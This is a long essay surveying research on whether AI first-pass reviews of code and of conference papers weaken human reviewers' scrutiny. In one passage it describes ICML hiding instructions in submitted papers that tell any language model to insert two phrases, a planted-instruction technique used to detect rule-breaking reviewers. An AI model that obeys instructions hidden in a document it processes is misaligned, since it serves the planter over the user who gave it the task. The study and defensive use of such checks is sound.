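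The developers also could not know how good the review was. Each saw at most one complete review, without being told it was complete, and many also saw one of GPT-4's weaker reviews under the same description. If complacency comes from a long run of good results, one review can't produce it. Most developers now have much more experience with AI reviews. Of the 2,590 in the *Level Up!* survey, 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on a pull request they were reviewing.

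A better simulation would give developers accurate AI reviews for several weeks, then a review that lists every fault except one serious one. The circuit-board experiment did something similar on a small scale.

### Would a human's comments have the same effect?

Reviewers might react the same way to any list of faults, whether an AI or a person wrote it. A few years earlier, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) had tested in *Primers or Reminders?* whether a single comment from a human reviewer influences the next reviewer.

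In an online experiment, 85 developers each reviewed one of two changes to a Java program. Each change contained three bugs, two of the same kind and one of a different kind. About half of the developers saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two similar bugs. The researchers counted how many developers found the other similar bug and how many found the different one.

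| What the comment pointed out | Bug | Found with the comment | Found without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked empty value | Similar | 13 of 21 (62%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |
| Unchecked empty value | Different | 14 of 21 (67%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| Mishandled unusual case | Similar | 10 of 22 (45%) | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Mishandled unusual case | Different | 13 of 22 (59%) | 16 of 25 (64%) |

The comment about an empty value had a large effect. Programmers rarely check whether a function can handle an empty value, because they expect the calling code to prevent it. The comment reminded them to check. Reviewers already look for unusual cases, and a comment about one made no clear difference.

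Anchoring on an AI review can be useful. Suppose an AI reviewer flags one unchecked value but misses another just like it ten lines down. The AI's comment may make the human much more likely to find the second one, which would raise the residual detection rate for that kind of fault.

Only the rows for different bugs test for harm. In both cases, fewer people found the different bug after seeing a comment, but neither difference was statistically significant. Spadini and colleagues conclude that existing comments act as reminders and don't distract, and that there is no reason to hide them. They add that even a much larger experiment would probably have found only a trivial effect.

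That seems too confident. When both changes are combined, which the paper doesn't do, 63% of those who saw a comment found the different bug, compared with 71% of those who did not. With so few people, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from nearly 30 points lower to about 11 points higher, so there could be no effect or a serious loss. Some of the developers who saw the comment about an unusual case said they missed the empty value because they were concentrating on unusual cases.

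The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the effect in the GPT-4 experiment is specific to AI. It shows that a human's comment can redirect a reviewer's attention, so at least part of the effect probably doesn't come from trust in machines. But one comment about a real bug is very different from nine comments about mostly minor issues. A proper test would give all reviewers the same list of comments, telling some that a colleague wrote it and others that an AI did.

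### Later experiments

As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the GPT-4 experiment. The closest study is *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026). Its 34 participants all had programming experience, and about a quarter were students. Each participant decided whether to accept or reject each of nine small changes to a Python project, with advice from GPT-4o, a later version of GPT-4.

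When participants saw only the AI's verdict, they agreed with it 67% of the time. When they also saw its review comments, agreement rose to 89%. When detailed explanations attached to particular pieces of code were added, agreement fell to 77%, although participants said they trusted this version most. Only the difference between 67% and 89% was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A programming error had also skewed which code changes appeared with which kind of advice.

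The comments evidently persuaded people, but it is less clear whether they did so too easily. The AI's verdict always matched the project's actual decision, so anyone who followed it was right by the study's standard. Gao and colleagues included no wrong advice and no group without AI, so they could not measure over-reliance or the effect on what people found for themselves. Every participant who expressed doubt about the AI's reasoning had seen the detailed version, which fits the idea that explanations give people something to argue with.

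Developers may like starting from an AI review, though Tufano and colleagues advise against it. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers tried one tool that presented an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on request. Overall, they preferred starting with the AI review, but their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. The trial did not measure how many faults they found.

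### How much do current AI reviewers find?

GPT-4 is much less capable than the models developers now use. Current AI reviewers are often agents that can search a project's other files and run its code, rather than only read the change. If they find a much larger share of the faults, a careless human reviewer does less damage.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 1,000 past changes to 98 open-source projects, each of which had introduced a known bug. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and the rest were found later. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs in its five most serious comments. The best result for a model from February 2026 was 47.7%, so the share rose by about half in five months. The tests were run in July, and models have improved since.

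The agent found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Combined, the agent's and the reviewers' findings cover 82.1% of the bugs. Reviewers who started from the agent's review would match that figure only if they searched just as well with the review in front of them, and the GPT-4 experiment casts doubt on that.

We can estimate how much that doubt matters. The agent missed 28.1% of the bugs, and the human reviewers had caught a little over a third of those. Suppose that seeing the agent's review cut this rate by the same proportion as in the GPT-4 calculation, where it fell from 50% to 14%. The humans would then find about a tenth of the bugs the agent missed, and together they and the agent would catch about 75% of all bugs. That is seven points below what the two could catch without the loss of attention, but well above the 50% that people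 had found alone. With GPT-4, the same loss of attention eliminated the whole benefit.

The comparison makes the agent look somewhat better than it should. The human figure of 50% comes from how Yang and colleagues chose the cases, so it doesn't measure how good reviewers are in general. The benchmark also contains only bugs, while most of the faults in the GPT-4 experiment concerned maintainability. Yang and colleagues found that humans did considerably better relative to agents on that kind of fault. Agents' detection also fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further changes from a large company's private code. Fewer of the bugs in that code were visible in the changed lines, and spotting them more often required knowledge of the rest of the project.

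Other benchmarks give very different figures:

- *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) also uses known bugs and traces each one back to the change that introduced it. The strongest agents found only about a third of them, and Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%.
- *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) reports that seven models found between 34% and 63% of the issues in its test set. Between 46% and 63% of their comments were correct.
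- *OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports detection rates of only 5% to 29% on a set of issues drawn from human and AI comments. The configurations that found the most were right in only 7% to 8% of their comments.

The differences are too large to be explained by the models alone. Claude Opus 4.6 was in that last group, with a detection rate below 30%, but it found 47.7% of the bugs in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Some benchmarks count only confirmed bugs, while others count anything a reviewer might reasonably have raised. Valid comments can also lower a precision score if they are missing from the list of correct answers.

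How much a team should worry about its reviewers depends on the share of faults the agent finds in the team's own code. Suppose the agent finds a third of the faults and unaided reviewers would find half. If reviewers then catch only 14% of the faults the agent misses, the total is about 43%, and the team would be better off without the agent. If the agent finds 72%, the total can't fall below what reviewers would find alone unless they ignore a good many of its correct findings. Yang and colleagues recommend that teams build a private benchmark from bugs in their own history. A team could use one to find out which of these situations it is in.

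Even the best agents contribute very little to some kinds of review. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) looks at reviews of the instruction files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Given the same change and the full project, three AI reviewers each raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised, and together they raised 6.9%. The AI reviewers commented on formatting and broken references, while people asked whether something was missing or whether a rule should exist. This measure gives the AI reviewers no credit for problems that people overlooked. But if a developer reads one of these files less carefully because an AI has already reviewed it, the AI's review will include hardly any of the objections the developer would have made.

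## What has changed in real code review since AI reviewers arrived?

The developers in the GPT-4 experiment did at most three reviews each and knew they were in a study. Records from working projects cover months or years of ordinary reviews. But nobody plants faults in these projects, so the records show how much reviewers wrote and how quickly they approved changes, not what they missed.

### Automated checks before generative AI

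Reviewers worked alongside automated tools well before language models could comment on code. Many projects adopted continuous integration, a service that builds the program and runs its tests whenever someone proposes a change. In *The silent helper*, Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik (2020) studied 685 GitHub projects that had adopted continuous integration and found that people discussed pull requests less afterwards. The number of updates to pull requests didn't fall enough to explain this, so developers seemed to be doing the same work with less discussion.

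*Effects of Adopting Code Review Bots on Pull Requests to OSS Projects* (Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues, 2020) examines 1,194 open-source projects over the year before and the year after they added a review bot. Nearly all of these bots simply reported how much of the code the project's tests covered. The paper concludes that developers communicated less after adoption, but the effect is small. Human comments on merged pull requests rose slightly at adoption, then declined month by month. In the paper's model, that decline takes about a year to cancel the initial rise.

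Wessel and Vargovich later studied GitHub Actions, which projects use to automate tests and other routine steps, and found more discussion of accepted pull requests and less of rejected ones. So automation doesn't always reduce discussion. These older tools are also only a rough guide to AI reviewers, because a coverage report leaves almost the whole review to people, while an AI reviewer comments on many of the things a colleague would.

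### A million pull requests

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of the new tools. It covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects, between May 2022 and February 2026. The researchers divided each project's history into three eras. The pre-LLM era ends when a large language model (LLM) first reviews a pull request, the LLM era ends when an AI agent first reviews one, and the agent era covers everything after that.

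A single pull request can start an era, so a project can be in its agent era while people still do most of the reviewing. The projects fell into three groups by how quickly they adopted AI reviewers.

| Group | Share of projects | Pull requests with an LLM reviewer, LLM era | Pull requests with an agent reviewer, agent era | Days per 1,000 lines, pre-LLM era | Change by agent era |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
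| Gradual adoption | 46% | 8% | 36% | 8.5 | −2.5 |
| Rapid LLM adoption | 22% | 91% | 93% | 5.4 | −0.1 (not significant) |
| Rapid agent adoption | 32% | 19% | 76% | 10.4 | −4.5 |

Reviews got faster in two of the groups, but the measure of speed is a little misleading because it divides the time from opening a pull request to the final decision by the number of changed lines. A decision that takes two days counts as ten days per thousand lines for a 200-line change, but as five for a 400-line change. In the two groups that got faster, pull requests with agent reviewers were more likely to be large, which may explain part of the gain. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because reviews that an agent started in those groups were also less likely to take more than two days, regardless of the size of the change.

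The finding most relevant to the worry about weakened critique comes from reviews that an agent opened or that involved several agents. In 75% to 95% of these, the agent posted a summary of the change and a person then replied with one short comment. In one case, an agent summarised a bug fix, the human reviewer wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project merged the fix.

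Human-only reviews in the LLM era were also short, with a median of two human comments. The difference may therefore be one comment, and nobody has checked whether that missing comment would have raised an objection or just said thank you.

It also isn't clear that the agents caused the short replies. Zhong and colleagues sorted pull requests by the order in which people and machines commented, so uncontroversial changes will end up in patterns with little human discussion. The same problem affects a result that points the other way. When a person commented first and an LLM joined in later, the median review had four human comments, twice as many as without AI. People probably speak up early, and keep talking, when a change is difficult, so the LLM may not have caused the extra discussion.

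### Did review quality fall?

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the faster reviews were not better ones, and that most ways of combining people with AI reviewers carry a higher risk to quality. They measure quality by counting six warning signs, adapted from earlier research on human review:

- The review takes more than two days.
- The change is longer than 500 lines.
- Reviewers ask for changes more than three times.
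- The description is empty or gives no context.
- Nobody except the author takes part.
- The same reviewer handles at least half of the author's pull requests, a pattern known as "Review Buddies".

Across the LLM and agent eras, 69% to 76% of human-only reviews had at least one warning sign, compared with 78% to 94% of reviews involving AI. Most of the gap comes from the warning sign Review Buddies, which appeared in 16% of human-only reviews, 60% of reviews with an LLM and 53% of reviews with an agent.

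The Review Buddies warning sign becomes more common almost automatically when a project adopts an AI reviewer. Suppose three colleagues each review a different third of a programmer's pull requests, which doesn't trigger the warning. The team then sets up an AI account to comment on every pull request, and the colleagues carry on as before. The AI now reviews all of the programmer's work, so every one of those pull requests counts as a case of Review Buddies. In the paper's model, the sign was already several times as likely on pull requests with simple rule-based bots before generative AI arrived, which also suggests that it detects automated accounts more than narrow-minded reviewing.

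The measure reflects a reasonable concern that an AI that overlooks a certain kind of fault may overlook it in everyone's code, whereas three colleagues have different blind spots. But this makes the review worse only if the colleagues have stopped looking, and Review Buddies can't show whether they have.

The sign for missing reviewers has the opposite problem, because it counts an AI as a reviewer. A pull request that no colleague has looked at raises no warning as long as an AI has commented. None of the six signs measures how many faults reached users. Zhong and colleagues cite earlier research that linked low participation in reviews to more defects after release, but that research covered human participants. Their study is good evidence about speed and about who comments when, but it doesn't show whether reviews now catch fewer faults.

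### One company, before and after

Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Code Review In Practice*, studied what happened when the home appliance company Beko introduced an AI reviewer based on GPT-4. They analysed 4,335 pull requests from three projects, including 1,568 from after the tool was introduced. The AI averaged 3.65 comments per pull request. Human reviewers averaged 0.31 before it arrived and 0.28 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

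An average of 0.31 means that at least two-thirds of pull requests drew no human comment even before the AI arrived, so there was little human critique to lose. The average also combines very different results from the three projects.

| Project | Human comments per pull request, before | After | Time to close, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-commerce portal | 0.14 | 0.29 | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min |
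| Management platform | 0.37 | 0.08 | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min |
| AI solutions hub | 0.50 | 0.49 | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min |
| All three | 0.31 | 0.28 | 5 h 52 min | 8 h 20 min |

On the management platform, human comments fell by nearly four-fifths and pull requests closed in half the time. This could be because reviewers approved code without checking it closely once the AI had commented, or because authors fixed what the AI found before a colleague looked. On the e-commerce portal, human comments doubled and pull requests took longer to close. The two projects used the same tool in the same company but changed in opposite directions, so the overall figure of 0.28 is a poor guide to what another team should expect.

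Code authors fixed some things early, making 88 updates after the AI's comments and before any human comment, compared with 69 after a human had commented. They also marked 73.8% of the AI's comments as resolved, although they had to choose some label before merging and may not always have chosen carefully. GitHub reports from interviews that developers who ran a Copilot review before opening a pull request removed many trivial problems and cut the back-and-forth with reviewers by roughly a third. GitHub sells Copilot, so it has an interest in this result, but adding missing tests and tidying imports before review very likely saves some comments.

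Of 22 Beko developers who answered a survey, 16 gave a middling or slightly lower answer when asked how many of the AI's issues they could have found by hand. If they are right, they would have found some of these issues themselves and missed others. One respondent worried that reviewers would not look for more issues themselves because they would assume that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it".

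The study has no comparison group of projects without the tool. Much of the data also comes from the summer, when many of Beko's developers are on holiday, which could explain some of the longer closing times. Like Zhong and colleagues, the researchers didn't count the faults that got through review.

### What do reviewers say they do now?

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* gives the fullest account of what reviewers think about while they read code, which comment counts can't show. It draws on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses at a large software company in 2026. Of the respondents, 82% had used AI for review themselves, and only 1% had no experience of AI review.

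In the survey, 71% said they focused more on higher-level concerns such as design and intent than they had before people began writing code with AI, while 14% disagreed. The interviews suggest two reasons. Some reviewers trusted the AI to deal with small defects and used the time saved to think about the design. Others had too much code to review to read it line by line. Both groups would agree with the survey statement, but only the first is likely to be finding more serious faults than before. Many reviewers seem to be short of time, since 47% said they more often failed to review as thoroughly as they wanted, compared with 19% who said this happened less often.

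Focusing more on design could still improve the review as a whole. If reviewers leave small defects to the AI and spend more time on questions it rarely raises, such as whether a rule for coding agents should exist, their findings will overlap less with the AI's and the two together will find more. However, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* warns that reviewers who look only at intent may lose their understanding of how the code works, even if they review attentively, and then find it harder to fix or extend later.

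AI may also make it easier to object, which the usual explanations for complacency would not predict. One interviewee said that a reviewer can now tell an author "it's the AI that's complaining about your code, it's not me". In the survey, 31% said authors took comments less personally than before, and 12% disagreed. Some interviewees felt freer to raise small points as a result.

Several interviewees complained that authors no longer read their own code. "These days, they don't look at the code they're producing," one said, adding that when asked about a decision, authors replied that the AI had made it. The survey partly supports this, since 49% said authors were more often unable to explain or justify a change, while 26% said less often. But respondents did not report a significant rise in problems that the author should have caught, and they said authors ignored their comments less often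 than before. The researchers chose most of the interviewees for reviewing unusually large amounts of code, so these interviewees may see more than their share of careless work.

A reviewer's inattention is also more dangerous when the author hasn't read the code. Normally at least two people read a change before the merge, but if the author lets an AI write it and the reviewer relies on an AI to check it, perhaps nobody does.

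*Accountability in Code Review* (Alami, Jensen and Ernst, 2025) offers one explanation for declining care. It found that AI review weakens the shared accountability of peer review, partly because an AI can't return a favour and partly because people have less contact with each other. *Engagement in Code Review* (Alami et al., 2025) supports this with interviews. Engineers feel answerable to the team when colleagues review their code, but mainly to their own standards when an LLM does. This evidence describes what engineers feel, not how many faults they leave in. The effect should also be weaker when a colleague still reviews the code after the AI, unless that colleague only ever leaves one short comment.

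Using AI for review doesn't seem to help people keep up with the amount of code. In the *Level Up!* survey, 56% said keeping up had become harder since AI-assisted authoring arrived, and 22% said easier. *Level Up!* tested four measures of how much people used or encountered AI review, and none was associated with less difficulty. People who used AI for their own reviews reported slightly more difficulty. The most likely reason is that overloaded reviewers turn to AI. One reviewer had built his own review agent because he could have spent eight hours a day on reviews alone.

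Yet 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Both results can be true if each review takes less time but there are many more of them. But after relying on AI, 46% worried at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient.

### AI reviewing or AI-written code?

Much of this could have happened without AI reviewers. Programmers who write code with AI submit more and longer pull requests, and sometimes can't explain them. Their colleagues would have to skim some of these even if no AI had commented first. AI first-pass review can also reduce the number of human comments, and it has spread at the same time as AI-written code.

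AI-written code can also lead to AI review. *Level Up!* mentions a study of a company whose managers told developers to double their output with AI. The amount of code to review grew to match, and AI review largely replaced human review. Anyone who only compared the company's reviews before and after the AI reviewer arrived would blame the AI reviewer for effects that the extra code caused.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* acknowledges that the two can't be fully separated in practitioners' accounts. The paper uses blog posts and Reddit threads to build a theory with 26 factors and 67 links between them. In this theory, more code per reviewer leads to skimming, and polished AI code makes reviewers less wary, while scepticism about AI makes them read more closely. Practitioners disagree about whether fully automated review makes code better or worse. The sources include vendors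 and keen early adopters, so the theory is more useful for deciding what to measure than for establishing what has happened.

Some studies look only at AI-written code, and they don't show a simple loss of scrutiny. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) found in an eye-tracking experiment that 32 developers looked longer at code labelled as LLM-written, even though some said they treated all code alike.

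Other evidence on AI-written code is less reassuring. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* also cites research in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review at all. In the GitHub data that *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* analyses, more than half of the merged pull requests by AI agents had no human review in mid-2025. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests by people. But another study found that reviewers approved AI-written code more readily as they gained experience with it. In the GitHub data, whether independent review is more or less common for agents' code than for people's also depends on whether the developer who gave the agent its task counts as a reviewer or an author. These findings provide little evidence about how people review code after an AI has commented on it.

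The Beko study comes closest of the field studies to isolating the effect of AI review. It compares the same projects before and after they adopted the tool, and its data end in September 2024, before agents were writing whole pull requests in large numbers. Zhong and colleagues control for the size and type of each change and the experience of the people involved, but not for whether an AI wrote the code. The *Level Up!* survey asked people what had changed since AI-assisted authoring arrived, but almost everyone who answered had also experienced AI review, so there was almost no comparison group. The older studies of test services and coverage bots predate AI-written code, but those tools were too simple for the studies to settle the question.

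Human comments at AI organisations became much rarer even on code without traces of AI writing, which is a small hint that AI authorship doesn't fully explain the drop. AI reviewers could have contributed, but so could AI-written code that left no trace.

The GPT-4 experiment avoids the problem because developers in it reviewed the same programs with and without an AI review. A company could run a similar test on real work by switching on its AI reviewer for a random half of pull requests, recording which pull requests an AI had written, and counting the faults that turned up in each group over the following months. None of the field studies here did this.

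## Do scientific reviewers criticise less when they have AI help?

Machine learning conferences can provide the random assignment that the field studies of code review lack, because they handle tens of thousands of reviews at once and their organisers have long run experiments on the process. Usually, three or four researchers each read a submitted paper, score it and write comments, and the authors can reply. An area chair, a more senior researcher who oversees several papers, then weighs the reviews and recommends whether to accept the paper.

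Apart from the AAAI-26 pilot, most research on peer review concerns looser kinds of help than a full AI review. Reviewers in these studies were not given an AI's list of faults before they started, so the results are indirect evidence about AI first-pass review.

### Permission to use AI at ICML 2026

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at ICML, which received 24,661 papers that year. Each reviewer worked under one of two policies. The conservative policy banned language models. The permissive policy let reviewers use them to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text. It did not let them ask an AI for the paper's strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors, or a draft of the review.

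Authors could insist on the ban, but about 70% were happy with either policy. The organisers moved a random tenth of those authors' 16,877 papers to the ban and left the rest under the permissive policy.

| | AI banned | Limited AI use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
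| Mean review length (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The organisers also randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers to the two policies, about half to each. These reviewers would accept either policy and had only papers that allowed both. Kim and colleagues could compare reviews of the same paper for the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group. Scores and confidence again differed by less than a hundredth of a point.

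Reviewers with permission were therefore no more lenient, no harsher and no more confident, but they wrote longer reviews. The difference was 7% in the comparison between papers and 5.5% in the comparison within papers. The 7% difference is 250 characters, or two or three sentences.

Those sentences might contain extra criticism, or they might be padding. Area chairs rated the reviews of permissive-policy papers slightly higher, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, but adjusting for length removed half of that difference. An earlier experiment at NeurIPS 2022 found that people rate a review higher when it is made longer with nothing useful added. In the comparison within papers, the chairs' ratings did not differ.

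### What the ICML result leaves open

The ICML experiment varied whether referees were allowed to use AI, not whether they saw an AI review. A referee who uses a chatbot only to explain a proof and correct grammar has no AI-written list of faults to anchor on. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that it matters when interpreting a null result.

In an anonymous survey after the conference, 36.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy admitted to using AI in at least one forbidden way. About 24% had used it to think of feedback or questions, and 15% to identify strengths or weaknesses. One respondent reported sometimes being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment". But these reviewers were a minority, so even a substantial effect on their reviews would barely change the group's average.

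In the survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used AI anyway, often because they had too many papers to review or weren't sure what was allowed. ICML hid instructions in the papers that told any language model to include two particular phrases in its output. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), the conference caught 398 reviewers who were also authors, and rejected 497 of their papers. The check flagged only about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban, but it could only catch reviewers who gave an AI the whole file and left the phrases in.

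Rule-breaking matters because it makes the two groups more alike. Suppose that AI really does make reviewers less critical, so that someone who would raise eight objections alone raises six with AI. If everyone with permission uses AI and nobody under the ban does, the groups average six and eight objections, and the experiment shows the full difference of two. Now suppose that 90% of those with permission use AI, but so do 50% of those under the ban. The averages become 6.2 and 7.0. The difference shrinks to 0.8, although AI has exactly the same effect as before on each person who uses it. In general,

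measured difference = effect of using AI × (share using AI with permission − share using AI under the ban).

It is hard to say how much this shrank the ICML results. In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers with permission said they had used AI, 69 percentage points more than under the ban. On those figures, the measured difference would be about 70% of any real effect. But Kim and colleagues also ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a program that classifies text as written by a person or an AI. Among the randomly assigned reviewers, Pangram classed 48.2% of reviews written under the ban as human-written, compared with 35.4% of those written with permission. With that gap of only 13 points, the measured difference would be about an eighth of any real effect.

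Neither measure is very reliable. People who broke a rule may not admit it, even anonymously, and the survey excluded reviewers ICML had caught. Pangram makes mistakes, and it can't detect a reviewer who asked an AI about the paper and then wrote the review unaided.

The results set a rough limit on how much AI use could have affected scores. In the comparison between papers, a 95% confidence interval calculated from the published averages includes scores up to about 0.05 points higher when AI use was permitted. AI use, as measured by Pangram, differed by 22 percentage points between those two groups of papers. Dividing 0.05 by 0.22 suggests AI use could have raised a reviewer's score by as much as 0.23 points on the six-point scale without the experiment detecting it. A large effect on scores is therefore unlikely, but a small one is quite possible.

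Acceptance rates are even weaker evidence, because ICML's *LLM Policy* had announced that the chairs would compensate for any systematic differences they found between the two policies.

Even if everyone had obeyed the rules, scores would not measure depth of scrutiny. A referee might give a paper three out of six because its main experiment has no proper control group, or because its figures are hard to read. If AI help led referees to replace the first kind of objection with the second, average scores and acceptance rates could stay the same. Kim and colleagues did not count the objections in the reviews or rate how serious they were. The experiment also had no seeded faults, so it can't give a residual detection rate.

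Unaided referees may find so few flaws that AI help could hardly reduce the number. Kim and colleagues mention an earlier experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. If this is typical, even a mediocre AI reviewer could improve the review as a whole. However, the flaw may have been unusually hard to spot. Referees also judge whether a result is new and worth publishing, which an inserted flaw doesn't test.

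The survey doesn't settle the matter either. Of the reviewers who used AI, 76.2% said it had improved their reviews, 57.2% said it had made them more confident in their evaluations, and 83.7% said they had checked its output very or extremely carefully. Yet in the experiment, permission to use AI made no difference to reviewers' reported confidence. This could be because so many people ignored their assigned policy, or because reviewers are poor judges of how AI affects them.

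### AI comments on a finished review

The ICLR 2025 experiment by Thakkar and colleagues had much less trouble with compliance, because the conference sent reviewers the AI's comments for a random half of the reviews. Reviewers who received comments got them after submitting a complete review, and were nearly three times as likely to revise it as those in the control group.

Reviewers adopted 12,222 of the AI's 69,836 suggestions. Thakkar and colleagues used another language model to identify adopted suggestions, and its labels matched their own in 92% of test cases. Reviews in the feedback group grew by an average of 21 words, compared with 7 in the control group. Reviews that were revised after receiving comments grew by 80 words, but reviewers who choose to revise may be more conscientious anyway, so comparing the whole groups is a better guide to the AI's effect.

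Two AI researchers then compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Zou and Thakkar's blog post for the conference, *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, summarises this as the feedback improving quality in 89% of cases. That could easily mislead, because the comparison covered 100 reviews, all by people who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions they received, while more than three-quarters of the reviewers who received comments adopted none.

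In the published examples, reviewers used the AI's suggestions in different ways. One had called an assumption behind three theorems strong. When the AI asked why this was a problem, the reviewer added two earlier works that did not need the assumption and asked the authors to discuss the harder case without it. Another had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The AI pointed to the paper's Llama 2 results, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead. A third had objected that a paper covered only image classification. The AI suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer added both to the review word for word.

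All three count as adopted suggestions, and all three reviews became more specific. But the first reviewer did some further critical work, while the third relayed questions the AI had written. The designers had designed the AI not to add new criticisms, but it is hard to ask for a more specific objection without sometimes supplying one. A count of words or adopted suggestions doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the human.

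In the discussion that followed, authors wrote 6% more in reply to reviewers in the feedback group, and those reviewers wrote 5.5% more in return. More specific criticisms may have given both sides more to discuss, although some of the increase could be because there was more text to answer.

There is no sign that the AI's comments softened reviewers' judgement. Average changes in scores did not differ between the groups, either before or after the authors replied. ICLR accepted 32.3% of the papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of those with none, a difference that chance could explain. Among reviewers who received comments, those who revised their reviews were more likely than the rest to lower their score for soundness and to raise their confidence. Because they chose to revise, this isn't clear evidence that the comments had an effect, but it is the opposite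 of what we would expect if the comments had led them to drop objections.

The timing probably explains much of this. These reviewers had finished their own search before seeing the AI's comments, unlike the developers who started from GPT-4's review. The comments can change how clearly a reviewer expresses an objection, and occasionally add or remove one, but they come too late to affect where the reviewer looked.

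### Did reviewers still feel responsible?

For *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 people who had received the ICLR comments and interviewed nine of them. Respondents rated whether the AI had made reviewers feel less accountable for their reviews, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 as neutral. The average rating was 3.6, and a similar statement about feeling less ownership of the review averaged 3.9. Neither average differed significantly from neutral.

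Reviewers seem to have kept their sense of responsibility partly by treating the tool's comments as advice about wording. One reported "Some language changes, but not my decisions". Most of those who described their revisions had added explanations or examples, or clarified their comments. Several interviewees agreed that their reviews had improved but didn't find the tool very useful, because they saw reviewing as judging the research and had never needed much help with phrasing.

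Others resented the comments. Chen and colleagues describe the usual roles being reversed, with the AI prompting the reviewer to explain or justify something. Some people welcomed the reminder, but one interviewee complained, "It's like a critic", and said he would not return to a review once he had finished it. More experienced reviewers were less likely to make changes.

This resistance protects reviewers from over-reliance on the AI, but it can also lead them to ignore correct comments. For example, a referee who has objected that a paper lacks an analysis may ignore the AI's comment even if it correctly points out that the analysis is in section three. Independence from the AI is an advantage only when the reviewer's judgement is at least as good as the AI's.

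Software engineers told Alami and colleagues that they felt less answerable to their team when an AI reviewed their code. The ICLR reviewers, by contrast, were judging others' work and had finished their reviews before the AI commented. Reviewers who used AI at ICML 2026 often did so while still reading the paper, but only 11.1% told Kim and colleagues that their sense of ownership had decreased, while 68.6% said it had not changed and 20.3% said it had increased.

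Chen and colleagues studied an atypical group of reviewers. Most were students, 45 of the 51 were men, and 57% said they had revised their reviews, about twice the rate in the full experiment. People who had ignored the AI's comments probably had little interest in answering questions about them. Chen and colleagues also didn't see the reviews, so they couldn't check whether people who said they felt responsible had reviewed responsibly.

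### Higher scores for weak papers

Some reviewers use AI without any conference asking them to. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) ran a commercial AI-text detector on the 28,028 reviews at ICLR 2024. To allow for false alarms, they subtracted the rate at which it flagged reviews from before ChatGPT existed. They estimated that at least 15.8% of the 2024 reviews had AI assistance.

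AI-assisted reviews gave scores that were 0.14 points higher on average than human reviews of the same paper, on a scale from 1 to 10. When an AI-assisted review and a human one gave different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time.

A small difference in scores can still affect which papers a conference accepts. Russo Latona and colleagues paired papers with similar content and identical scores from all but one reviewer. In each pair, the remaining review was AI-assisted for one paper but not the other. ICLR accepted the papers with the AI-assisted review 3.1 percentage points more often, and for borderline papers the difference was 4.9 points.

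Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out differences between papers but not between reviewers. A referee with four reviews due tomorrow might use AI and might also give each paper the benefit of the doubt. The scores would then be higher because the referee was in a hurry, and a ban on AI would not lower them.

Random assignment at ICML deals with this problem, and the experiment found no difference in scores. The two results are still compatible, because the 0.14-point difference at ICLR is equivalent to about 0.08 points on ICML's scale, and the ICML experiment could have missed a difference as large as 0.23.

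In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) studied more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three conferences to find out whether AI-assisted reviewers favour AI-assisted papers. At first, it seemed that they did. The table shows how much higher the scores in AI-assisted reviews were than those in human reviews at ICLR in 2024 and 2025, on the same 1-to-10 scale.

| Comparison | Human-written papers | AI-assisted papers | Extra for AI-assisted papers |
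|---|---|---|---|
| All papers, adjusted for research area | +0.25 | +0.63 | +0.38 |
| Reviews of the same paper | +0.24 | +0.34 | +0.10 |
| Accepted papers only, adjusted for research area | −0.05 | +0.08 | +0.13 |

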